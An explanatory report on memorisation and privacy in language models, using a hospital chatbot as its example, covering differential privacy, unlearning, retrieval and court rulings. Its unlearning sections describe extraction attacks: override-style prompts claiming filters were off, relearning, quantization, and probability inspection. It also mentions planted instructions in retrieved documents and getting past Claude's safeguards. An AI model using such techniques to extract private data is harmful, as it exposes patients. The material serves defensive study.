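The usual method computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each of the B examples in a batch and then moves the weights according to

(1/B) Σ cᵢgᵢ + (σ/B) N(0, I)

Here cᵢ scales each gradient to a length of at most 1, and N(0, I) is random noise drawn separately for every weight, with σ setting the amount. If thousands of letters end with advice to see a GP, their gradients point in similar directions and add up to far more than the noise. One patient's phone number contributes at most 1/B, which the noise can hide. The developer also picks each batch at random and adds up the privacy loss over all the training steps to get the final ε.

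The differential privacy guarantee still holds if someone steals the weights, because no later computation can weaken it without using the private data again (*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, 2026). *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) regards this as a poor fit for services that reveal only a model's outputs, since they take on the burden of protecting against an attacker who has the weights. The extra protection is valuable to a hospital that may share its model or lose a copy. A privacy backdoor can bring the actual leakage close to the guaranteed limit without breaking the guarantee.

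### One patient with many letters

The guarantee covers one unit, and if the unit is a letter, a patient with several letters gets a weaker one. In the simplest calculation, ε is multiplied by the number of letters:

| Letters from one patient | ε for the patient | Largest ratio allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 55 |
| 5 | 10 | about 22,000 |
| 20 | 40 | about 2 × 10¹⁷ |

The allowance δ grows too. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that such general conversions tend to overstate the loss, and that a calculation for the specific method gives a more accurate figure. But giving someone with K records the same protection as someone with one still takes K times the noise. The usual alternative is to keep one randomly chosen record per person.

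The hospital can also define the unit as all of one patient's records. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recommends considering this where people contribute several records, because protecting each record separately may not stop a model from memorising a bank account number that appears in many of one person's records. Even then, relatives mentioned in letters are not fully protected if their details appear under several patients' names.

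### What the noise costs

In Noor and colleagues' experiment, differential privacy with ε = 5 stopped the leak. In 9,600 tests across four models, no model reproduced a planted detail, even one that appeared 50 times. Drawing ten random answers for each detail didn't recover any either. The formal guarantee for 50 copies is practically worthless, so the method did much better here than it is guaranteed to.

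However, the models learned much less. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy fell from 79% to 47% and Gemma-2-2B's from 87% to 74%. VaultGemma's fell from 54% to 32%, about the same as guessing among three possible answers. Some of the apparent protection may reflect how little these models learned from the data.

Private training can also make a model make up more facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a 6-billion-weight model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that were mostly too recent for the model to know. They had it write articles on those topics and used another model to check the claims. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the claims were correct. After fine-tuning, 37.7% were correct without differential privacy, 33.8%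 at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Fine-tuning at ε = 8 therefore produced no measurable gain in accuracy.

Human checkers found a larger difference. Among the better articles, the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims but only 32% of the private model's at ε = 16. The usual measure of prediction quality didn't reveal the problem, because the private model often predicted text better while getting more facts wrong. The hospital would therefore have to check draft letters for invented diagnoses and doses as well as for leaks.

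### VaultGemma

Google applied differential privacy from the start of pre-training for VaultGemma, a model it released in September 2025. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's technical report, the model has 1 billion weights and was trained on the same 13-trillion-token dataset as an earlier Gemma model. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

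Google tested the model on about a million passages from the training data, giving it 50 tokens from each and comparing the next 50 it generated with the original. Google detected no memorisation, even when it allowed differences of up to 10%. All the ordinary Gemma models in the comparison had memorised some text.

This protection made the model considerably less capable:

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
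|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a description continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna (2025), in Google's announcement *VaultGemma*, estimate that privately trained models are roughly five years behind models trained without privacy protection. Private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than usual. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences, so that patterns shared across the sequences would outweigh the noise added for privacy.

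Repeated text is the main gap in the guarantee. Google's data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counted as a separate unit. By the calculation above, seven copies raise ε from 2 to 14 and the permitted ratio to about 1.2 million. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that the model can learn a fact that appears in many sequences, and say that the unit should be a person where the data make that possible.

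Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested this gap with over 14,000 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for a Llama model of the same size. One of VaultGemma's completions was the second half of a long code of apparently random characters, which a model could hardly have guessed. Two of 200 simple queries also returned real people's details, but the researchers could not confirm that these came from the training data. The results are compatible with Google's, because a uniform sample of a million passages contains few that are heavily repeated.

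No larger open model with private pre-training seems to have appeared by December 2026. Google's 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, by Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, still started from VaultGemma and moved on to private fine-tuning. The methods are improving, though. Wang, Bu and Zhang found a way to choose training settings on a small private model and transfer them to a larger one, which should make larger models cheaper to develop. They tested it on models up to the GPT-2 family.

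VaultGemma's privacy guarantee doesn't cover data later used to fine-tune it, and private fine-tuning doesn't remove what a model already memorised in pre-training.

### Refusals and output filters

A developer can also train a finished model to withhold personal details. Szep and colleagues showed their models pairs of texts, one with names masked and one with names visible, and trained them to prefer the masked version. This took less computation and was more stable than differential privacy, and it remained considerably more effective when the researchers sampled many answers. Differential privacy did best on another measure, cutting the number of answers containing any name from the discharge summaries by more than 60%.

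This kind of training may leave the memorised details in the model's weights, and attacks that undo a chatbot's safety training could still extract them.

An output filter is a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it. One design blocks any answer that shares a long run of tokens with the training data. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which a filter blocked every exact match, but users could extract memorised information by asking for it in a slightly different style. If the hospital's filter blocks runs of 50 tokens, a chatbot that changes one word in every 40 can reproduce a whole letter. A paraphrase can also reveal the diagnosis without matching any long run.

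An exact-match filter that blocks only long runs of tokens can miss a name and a diagnosis, which may take up only six tokens. But a filter that blocks every six-token match would also block "The patient was discharged in a stable condition". Exact-match filters can also create a leak. If a user asks the chatbot to repeat a guessed sentence and the filter blocks the answer, the user learns that the sentence was probably in the training data.

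Such filters still help prevent accidental disclosure to staff, who aren't trying to get around them, but they offer no protection once someone has stolen the weights.

### Fine-tuning or retrieval

With retrieval, the hospital may be able to keep its patients' letters in a database instead of training the model on them. A stolen copy of the weights would then contain none of these letters. When a doctor asks about Mrs Novak, the application checks which records the doctor may see, finds the relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The hospital can withdraw a doctor's access, correct a letter or delete it, and the change takes effect at the next search, provided the application updates its index.

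Retrieval can leak data in other ways. A mistake in the access rules can give a user another patient's complete and accurate letter, whereas extraction from weights often yields fragments mixed with invented text. The application therefore has to check permissions before it searches, because telling the model to keep a letter secret is a weak safeguard once the letter is in the prompt. A document in the database could also contain hidden instructions that lead the model to disclose other passages.

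Passages from the letters that are included in the prompt also go to whoever runs the model, and may remain in that operator's logs. The operator might be one of the inference providers that intruders have broken into. The search index needs protection too, because it holds the text of the letters or numerical summaries of them. Running the model on the hospital's own servers removes the outside provider, but not the logs or the index.

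Adding noise to the search is a poor substitute for access control. *ScoreShield* (2026) applied differential privacy to the scores that measure how well each stored passage matches a question. In one test, a Gemma model answered about 46% of questions correctly without retrieval and 55% with it. With noise at ε = 1, accuracy fell to 39%, lower than without retrieval. Accuracy came close to its noise-free level only at ε = 100, where the privacy guarantee is almost meaningless.

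Fine-tuning is better for teaching a model a style or skill, while retrieval is better for supplying facts about a particular person. To draft Mrs Novak's letter, the chatbot needs her record and the hospital's writing style, but not the other patients' diagnoses. The hospital could fine-tune the chatbot on a small set of letters with the personal details removed, or on artificial letters generated by a differentially private model. The chatbot could then retrieve her record when a doctor asks for it.

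## Can data be removed from a trained model?

A developer can remove a record from a model by training the model again without that record. Other methods need less compute and adjust the finished weights, but in most tests so far they have only made the record harder to extract.

### Patching code, deleting rows and changing weights

Programmers fix a flaw such as those in PHP by changing particular lines of code, then test the fix by running the old attack on the new version. A database administrator can delete Mrs Novak's row and then search for her name to confirm that it is gone, although the row must also be deleted from the backups. In both cases, an engineer can find the place that needs changing.

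A letter's influence on a model has no single place. Training moves the weights in small steps, and each step starts from where the last one ended:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ(wₜ)

Here wₜ stands for all the weights before step t, η is the step size, and gₜ is the gradient for the letters used in that step. Suppose step 100 used Mrs Novak's letter. An engineer with a complete log could subtract the change made in step 100. But the program calculated step 101 and every later step from weights that already included that change, so the result would differ from the weights that training without her letter would have produced.

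Facts are also spread out in the finished model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched off individual neurons, the small units that make up much of a language model, to see which ones it needed to recall a fact. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, 15 of the 18 facts tested each took between 44 and 273 neurons to remove. When the researchers interfered with the neurons that helped the model name Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges instead.

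Neurons also have several uses. One neuron in a Llama model helped it answer "John" to two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote a book of the New Testament. An engineer who disabled the neuron to remove one fact might damage the other.

### Training again without the record

In full retraining, the developer deletes the record from the training data and trains the model again from random weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often call this the "gold standard", because data that the training program never read cannot have affected the weights. Retraining a large general model is often prohibitively expensive, even if the developer handles many deletion requests together.

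The hospital can instead return to the public model it downloaded and repeat only the fine-tuning, without Mrs Novak's letters. This takes much less computation than training a model from scratch, and it completely removes the letters' influence as long as the hospital doesn't start from its own fine-tuned version. It does not affect anything the public model learned about her from the web.

Finding all the data to remove is the hard part. One person's details may appear in twenty of her own letters and in her son's. Near-copies also matter, because when Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues deleted passages from the training data and retrained their models, the remaining near-copies let the models complete many of those passages.

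Even thorough removal does not control what the model outputs. Bogen and colleagues point out that a retrained model may still generate a deleted phone number, because it has learned the format of phone numbers. If a user supplies enough details about Mrs Novak, the model may infer her illness even if it was not trained on her letters, as in attribute inference.

### Training in shards

A developer who expects deletion requests can organise the training so that each request affects only part of it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues set out the best-known method in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The hospital would divide its 10,000 letters into, say, 20 shards of 500 and train a separate model on each. To answer a question, it would combine the 20 models' predictions. If a patient wanted one letter deleted, the hospital would retrain only the model that used it, on the other 499 letters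 in that shard. It could save more work by storing copies of each model during training and restarting from the last copy made before training reached that letter.

The savings shrink as requests accumulate. With s shards and r deleted letters scattered at random, the expected number of models to retrain is

s × (1 − (1 − 1/s)ʳ)

With 20 shards, removing one letter affects one model, removing ten affects about eight, and removing a hundred affects nearly all 20. Removing one patient's twenty letters would affect about 13 models if they were scattered across the shards, so the hospital should put all of a patient's letters in the same shard.

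Each model also learns from only 500 letters, which probably makes it worse at rare cases, and running 20 models takes more computing power than running one. Bogen and colleagues add that a developer cannot apply such methods to a model already trained in the ordinary way. This rules out the methods for nearly all large models in use.

### Adjusting the finished weights

Approximate unlearning starts from the trained model and tries to make it behave as if it had never seen certain data. A very common version, called gradient difference, trains the model further to minimise

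−L(forget) + λ L(retain)

L(forget) is the loss on the data to forget, such as Mrs Novak's letters, and L(retain) is the loss on data the model should still handle well. The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so the program raises the loss on her letters while keeping it low on the retained data. λ sets how much weight the retained data gets.

The first term has no natural stopping point, since the loss can keep rising until the model breaks down. *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026) describes what happened when a team at Hefei University of Technology applied an existing unlearning method. Asked where someone lived, the model repeated a single word, and it gave the same word when asked about the hair colour of a person in a picture. This model would have scored well on a test that counted only disclosed secrets.

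Negative preference optimization (NPO) reduces the problem by making smaller changes to the model once the unwanted answer is much less probable than it was in the original.

Unlearning should raise the model's loss on the letter to what it would have been if the model had never trained on it. In the earlier example, that was 2.2 per token, compared with 1.9 for models that had trained on it. The formula doesn't contain this figure. If unlearning raises the loss to 6, the letter stands out again, this time because its loss is suspiciously high. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) shows that an attacker can work out what a model was made to forget. The attack first identified the person or thing the model had been made to forget, then reconstructed 86% to 95% of the forgotten questions on three benchmarks. A chatbot that behaves oddly only when someone mentions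 Mrs Novak may therefore reveal that she asked for deletion.

Some approximate methods come with a proof that the resulting model is similar, by a stated mathematical measure, to one retrained without the removed data. According to Bogen and colleagues, these proofs rely on assumptions that may not hold in practice, and researchers developed nearly all of the methods for models that sort inputs into categories.

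Further training on other data does not reliably erase what a model has learned either. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model a series of facts and examined those it could no longer answer questions about. When the training had repeated a fact in the same words, the statement of that fact kept about 69% of the log-probability it had originally gained.

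### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing data's influence from a model's weights and suppressing unwanted outputs. Most unlearning methods for language models suppress outputs, as output filters do, and resemble the training that teaches chatbots to refuse requests.

Like those filters, suppression offers little protection if the hospital publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads them can change them, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning.

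Compressing a model can undo suppression, even unintentionally. Developers often compress a model by storing each weight in four bits, which allows only 16 different values. Unlearning usually changes the weights very little, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. If it changes a weight from 0.4173 to 0.4169, both numbers will probably round to the same value, erasing the change. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge meant to be removed before compression and 83% after it.

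### The Microsoft and Massachusetts study

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested whether ordinary questions and instructions could bring back forgotten facts. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, and then tried to make it forget some of this material.

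The researchers compared six methods. Two changed only the model's input, and these did so badly on standard tests that the researchers did not attack them. The other four changed the weights. NPO and a simpler variant, SimNPO, discourage the original answers. AltPO also teaches the model plausible alternatives, and RMU disrupts the model's internal activations when it processes the material it is meant to forget.

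The attacks covered 40 questions about two authors. A second model wrote prompts in eight styles and revised those that failed. Some prompts claimed to come from an academic researcher or said content filters were off, while others just asked for the full factual answer. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as recovery.

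| Method | Forget quality on the standard test | Average recovery | Range across the eight styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5–87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0–85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0–90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0–95.0% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% | – |

Forget quality is based on a statistical test of whether the model behaves differently from one that never trained on the forgotten authors. A score of 0.999 means that the test found no clear difference, not that the model forgot 99.9% of the facts. Finding no clear difference is weak evidence when there are only 40 questions.

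The recovery rates probably overstate how much information came back. In one case, the model answered that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, and still received a score of 0.739. A person who checked ten responses agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. Some answers are also easy to guess, such as that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but the paper gives no recovery rate for a model that was never trained on information about these authors.

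Other answers are hard to explain as guesses. The output of a model treated with AltPO repeated, almost word for word, the original statement that the same writer had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. The study is therefore good evidence that some facts targeted for removal remained in the weights, but 84.3% is a poor estimate of how many.

When the researchers asked the questions in seven other languages without any tricks, only 2.95% of responses counted as leaks. They measured these leaks differently, based on shared words, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

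### Evidence from inside the models

Facts that nobody could guess make a better test of unlearning. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a 2024 post on research by Deeb and Roger, describes a dataset of made-up people with random years of birth. The attacker fine-tunes the model on some of the facts it was meant to forget, then asks it about the others. One person's year of birth gives no clue to another's, so a correct answer has to come from information that was already in the weights. Across the study, this attack recovered up to 88% of the accuracy that the models had before unlearning.

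*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar result for private details. One unlearned model gave nonsensical answers to questions about postcodes and so scored 100% for forgetting. The researchers recovered 97% of the postcodes by examining the probabilities behind its answers. Someone who has stolen the weights can always compute these probabilities.

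Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge. Some did little better than chance on multiple-choice questions. But 新智元 reports that when Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities of the full answers, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right one first on most questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In some models, cybersecurity text seemed to act like a backdoor trigger and disrupt the model's calculations. With two of the unlearning methods, cancelling a single pattern in this disruption raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

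The facts were less accessible in the other nine models. These models may have lost some of the knowledge, or the unlearning may have damaged them in a way that this test did not reverse.

### The most promising results

Some newer methods make recovery harder. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds changes to minor components of a model's internal values, which other methods neglect. After an attacker retrained the model on related material, less of the forgotten knowledge returned, and the model did about as well as before on a general knowledge test. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compared several methods after reducing each model's accuracy on questions about hazardous topics to about 40%. Its own method generally slowed recovery under strong attacks, but the paper describes the result as "delayed rather than prevented recovery".

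A delay is useful against an attacker with limited access, but less so against a thief who has the weights and plenty of time. These experiments also tested the removal of whole subjects, such as cybersecurity, so they provide little evidence of how well the methods would remove one patient's letters.

Another approach is to build models whose knowledge is easier to delete. *Co-LMLM* (2026) keeps many facts in an external memory that the model queries while generating text. Deleting the relevant entries was enough to pass TOFU's forgetting test without making the model less capable. The hospital gets a similar benefit from retrieval.

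Anthropic has tested a method called GRAM, which adds separate groups of neurons to a model and trains only the matching group on each category of dangerous knowledge. A developer can then remove any group. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic has not used the method in any production model. Removing individual patients' data this way would require a separate group for each patient, which is a very different task.

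### Copies that a developer cannot reach

When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can replace it for everyone at once. If people have downloaded the weights, a corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it. Someone who keeps both versions can compare them, and if the text of a letter has become much less probable in the new one, that letter was probably the subject of a deletion request.

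Other people may also have fine-tuned the old model, compressed it or trained a smaller model on its answers. Correcting the original doesn't change these derived models. If another clinic has adapted the hospital's chatbot, the clinic has to start again from the corrected version, and the hospital may not know that the clinic's model exists.

Retraining a model also does not remove copies of its past answers. If a staff member posted one of its draft letters online, web scrapers may have copied it, and another company may have trained a model on it.

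### What to tell someone who asks for deletion

Whatever the law requires, an honest answer describes what the developer did to each copy. The hospital's answer to Mrs Novak would depend on which measures it took.

| What the hospital did | What it can truthfully say | What it cannot promise |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted her letters from the training files | It will not use those files to train another model on her letters | That the current model retains nothing |
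| Blocked her name in the chatbot's answers | Staff are less likely to see her details | That someone with the weights could not extract them |
| Used approximate unlearning | Her details did not appear in the tests it ran | That the model has forgotten her |
| Fine-tuned the public model again without her letters and withdrew the old version | It did not use her letters to train the new version | That nobody has a copy of the old version, or that the new one will never guess correctly |

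It should also tell her who else received the old model and whether those recipients have confirmed deleting it. "We have removed you from our AI" would be misleading in the first three cases, and incomplete in the fourth if copies of the old model remain elsewhere.

### Replacing a leaked credential

A password or access key is useful to a thief only while some system accepts it. If the hospital finds one of its database keys in a model's training data, it can create a new key, switch its programs to it and cancel the old one. That takes far less work than retraining, and it also makes the old key useless to anyone who extracts it from a stolen copy of the model. The hospital can check that the old key no longer works by trying to log in with it. If someone is already misusing the key, the hospital should cancel it immediately, even if that interrupts its services.

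Cancelling a key does not undo what a thief has already done with it, so the hospital also has to check the access logs since the leak. The new password should not resemble the old one, because someone who extracts "Ward7-Spring" may well try "Ward7-Summer". Replacing an encryption key does not protect encrypted files that a thief has already copied, because the old key still opens them.

The hospital should still remove the old key from its training data, so that later models don't learn it and nobody wastes time investigating it again. But it has little reason to retrain a model just to remove a key that no longer works.

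## Does the law treat a model as stored data?

Regulators and courts disagree about whether a model's weights count as stored data, and the answer may differ from one law to another. Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, however it is worded, so the hospital's chatbot reveals personal data even if it only paraphrases a record saying that Mrs Novak has diabetes. Copyright protects the wording of a text but not the facts in it, so the paraphrase does not copy a protected text. Reciting a pop song would, though it would probably reveal nothing private.

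### When is a model anonymous?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information. In *Algorithms that Remember* (2018), Veale, Binns and Edwards argued that some models might not be anonymous, because attackers can sometimes use membership inference or model inversion to learn about a model's training data. The law might therefore have to treat such models as personal data, and the paper explored what would follow if it did.

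The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, took a similar position six years later. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of both of these is insignificant for every person in the data:

- someone extracts personal data about them directly from the model
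- someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

Regulators have to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They must take into account each method's cost and time, any other information the person using it may have, and the chance that an unauthorized person obtains the model. This test is demanding for the hospital because one extractable letter out of 10,000 would be enough to fail it, and a patient's relative or employer may already know much of what the letter contains.

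The EDPB accepts that regulators may expect different levels of testing for a model that only employees can use and one that anyone can download. A hospital's model might therefore be judged anonymous while only its staff can use it, but not after the hospital publishes it.

A developer who claims that a model is anonymous has to support the claim with evidence. The table shows some of the evidence the EDPB suggests regulators look for, with illustrative examples for the hospital.

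| Evidence | At the hospital |
|---|---|
| Choice and preparation of data | Its reasons for using 10,000 letters, and how it removed names |
| Training method | The value of ε, if it used differential privacy |
| Limits on outputs | A filter for patients' names |
| Audits | A review of the training code |
| Attack tests | Its attempts at extraction, membership inference and model inversion |
| Amount of training data relative to the number of weights | 30 megabytes of letters for 8 billion weights, which leaves ample room for memorisation |

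Good test results are evidence only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. If the documents do not convince the regulator, the regulator can find that the developer failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted anything from the model.

The opinion does not bind courts. Jambert and De Cicco (2025) explain in *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* that national regulators must take the "utmost account" of it, and that the board may then issue a binding decision in a specific case.

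### Hamburg's contrary view

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection had reached the opposite conclusion a few months earlier. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models store no personal data, so merely keeping one on a server does not fall under the GDPR. The GDPR still applies to the training data, what users type in and what the chatbot answers.

One of the commissioner's arguments concerns tokens, the fragments in which text enters a model. The name "Mia Müller" enters as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The weights reflect how often "ller" follows "Mü", which the commissioner considers a fact about language, not about Mia Müller. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but those, unlike a fragment such as "ller", point to a particular person or to something that person owns.

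The commissioner accepts that attackers have made fine-tuned models reproduce training data. But under the court's case law, data are personal only if someone can identify the person legally and without disproportionate effort. Extraction takes expertise, may be illegal in Germany, and requires the original training data to confirm the result. The commissioner notes that the $200 Nasr and colleagues spent extracting data from ChatGPT covered the queries but not the researchers' time or the nine terabytes of text they used for checking.

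The argument about tokens is weak. Any text consists of fragments that mean little on their own, and a model that has memorised a passage makes its fragments very likely to appear in their original order. The argument about effort is better, and may well hold for someone mentioned only once in a large model's training data. It is much less convincing for a model like the hospital's. Researchers recovered many hidden addresses from models fine-tuned on the Enron emails, and someone who knows Mrs Novak doesn't need the training data to recognise a correct answer.

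Hamburg suggests leaving out illegal methods, whereas the EDPB wants regulators to consider unintended access to the model. This difference could decide whether a stolen model counts as personal data.

Other regulators are also divided. Hamburg cites 2023 guidance from Denmark's regulator, which compared a model to a statistical report containing only aggregated results. But Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), says that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

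VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data*, an analysis by a Swiss law firm, takes a position in between. It argues that the prompt links the model's contents to a person, so the answer for each application depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt. In *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 judgment about coded survey comments, the Court of Justice held that data with the names replaced by codes can be personal for an organisation that can identify the people, but not necessarily for one that can't. The case did not concern AI models, but it makes it more plausible that the same weights could be personal data for the hospital and anonymous for a stranger.

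### Unlawful training and orders to delete models

If a developer had no legal basis for using personal data in training, it may still be lawful to use the resulting model. The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

- If the developer uses the model itself and the model still contains personal data, the regulator decides case by case whether the unlawful training makes that use unlawful too.
- If another organisation uses such a model, it should first have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found an infringement.
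- If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, though it does apply to any personal data that users later enter.

Hamburg takes a simpler view that is more favourable to users of models. It holds only the developer responsible for unlawful training, so another organisation can use the model lawfully.

If a developer used data unlawfully to train a model, a regulator can also fine the developer or order it to erase that part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The order has to be proportionate, so the regulator may consider how serious the infringement was, what the measure would cost and whether retraining would solve the problem. A hospital that can repeat a short fine-tuning run therefore has a weaker case against an order than a company that would have to train a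 large model from scratch.

The best-known deletion orders come from the US Federal Trade Commission. In 2021 it required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built with users' photos, and in 2022 it required Weight Watchers to delete algorithms built with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. These orders covered the models because of how the companies had obtained or used the data, so a model can be subject to deletion even if it contains no personal data.

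### Song lyrics in Munich

For years, copyright disputes over AI were about the copies developers make for training or the text models output. Lemley and Cooper note that courts paid little attention to the model itself until November 2025, when rulings in London and Munich reached opposite results within a week.

GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians in Germany, brought the Munich case. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA complained that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of lyrics by nine well-known German authors in response to simple queries. The court largely agreed with GEMA, but dismissed a claim that OpenAI had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong people.

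The court compared the original lyrics with ChatGPT's answers. According to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, it ruled out coincidence because the matching texts were too long and complex. It then held that a memorised text counts as a copy. According to the headnotes to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), this is because the work is physically fixed in the model and someone can make it perceptible indirectly. The format doesn't matter, and the model doesn't have to produce the text every time.

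OpenAI relied on an exception in German law that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court replied that a memorised lyric serves no analytical purpose. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

These lyrics were an easy case. The tokens in the memorised text often had probabilities close to 100%, according to a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. It is less clear how the court would treat text that a model has memorised but nobody could obtain by asking, such as much of *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1.

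The same court went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno over six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store a work without keeping every detail. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court ordered Suno to stop storing the songs as parameters in its model. Unlearning that only suppresses the output might not comply with this order.

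OpenAI's case was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

### Photographs in London

Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty had accepted by the time of the trial that there was no evidence of training in the UK, and had dropped its claims about training and outputs. That left its claim that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported or dealt in.

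The High Court rejected this claim. According to Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*, the court reasoned that the weights were numerical parameters derived from training and had never contained a copy of Getty's images, and that using unlawful copies to make something does not make the result a copy.

Getty argues on appeal that, as a matter of law, an "infringing copy" does not have to contain an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge gave permission to appeal because the point was new and important and reasonable lawyers could disagree about it. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, and no judgment appears to have followed by early December.

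If Getty wins on this argument, a model that has memorised nothing could still be an infringing copy in the UK. That would go further than the Munich judgments, which depend on memorisation.

The two November judgments conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA showed the court long matching texts, while Getty had dropped its claims about outputs and argued that it did not need to show a stored copy. Both courts could be right about the model and works before them. The courts do describe weights differently, and an English court that saw evidence like GEMA's would have to decide whether a model stores the text that users can retrieve from it.

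A pending EU case may clarify part of this. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the Court of Justice thinks Google could be liable for answers from its Gemini chatbot that infringe copyright. The opinion does not bind the court, and a ruling about answers might not settle whether the model's weights are a copy.

### The open question in the United States

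When Lemley and Cooper published their article in 2026, US courts had not yet addressed whether a model contains copies. Some had rejected a different claim, that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data. Most of the more than 100 pending AI copyright lawsuits concern the copies made for training, as does the ruling against the legal-research company Ross that an appeals court upheld in September 2026 (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026)).

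Lemley and Cooper predict that, under current law, US courts will most likely apply a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this outcome unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

It is hard to decide what counts as straightforward extraction. Ahmed and colleagues' extraction of a *Harry Potter* book from Claude was cheap, but they first had to get past the model's safeguards, so judges might disagree about whether it was easy or an attack. A better extraction method could also make a model legally count as a copy without any change to its weights.

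### Consequences for the hospital

Suppose the hospital is in the EU. Its duties depend largely on whether its fine-tuned model contains personal data.

| Event | If the model contains personal data | If the model is anonymous, or Hamburg is right |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs Novak asks what data the hospital holds on her | Her right covers the model as well as files, logs and answers | Her right covers files, logs and answers |
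| She is entitled to erasure | The hospital may have to retrain the model | The hospital can keep the model |
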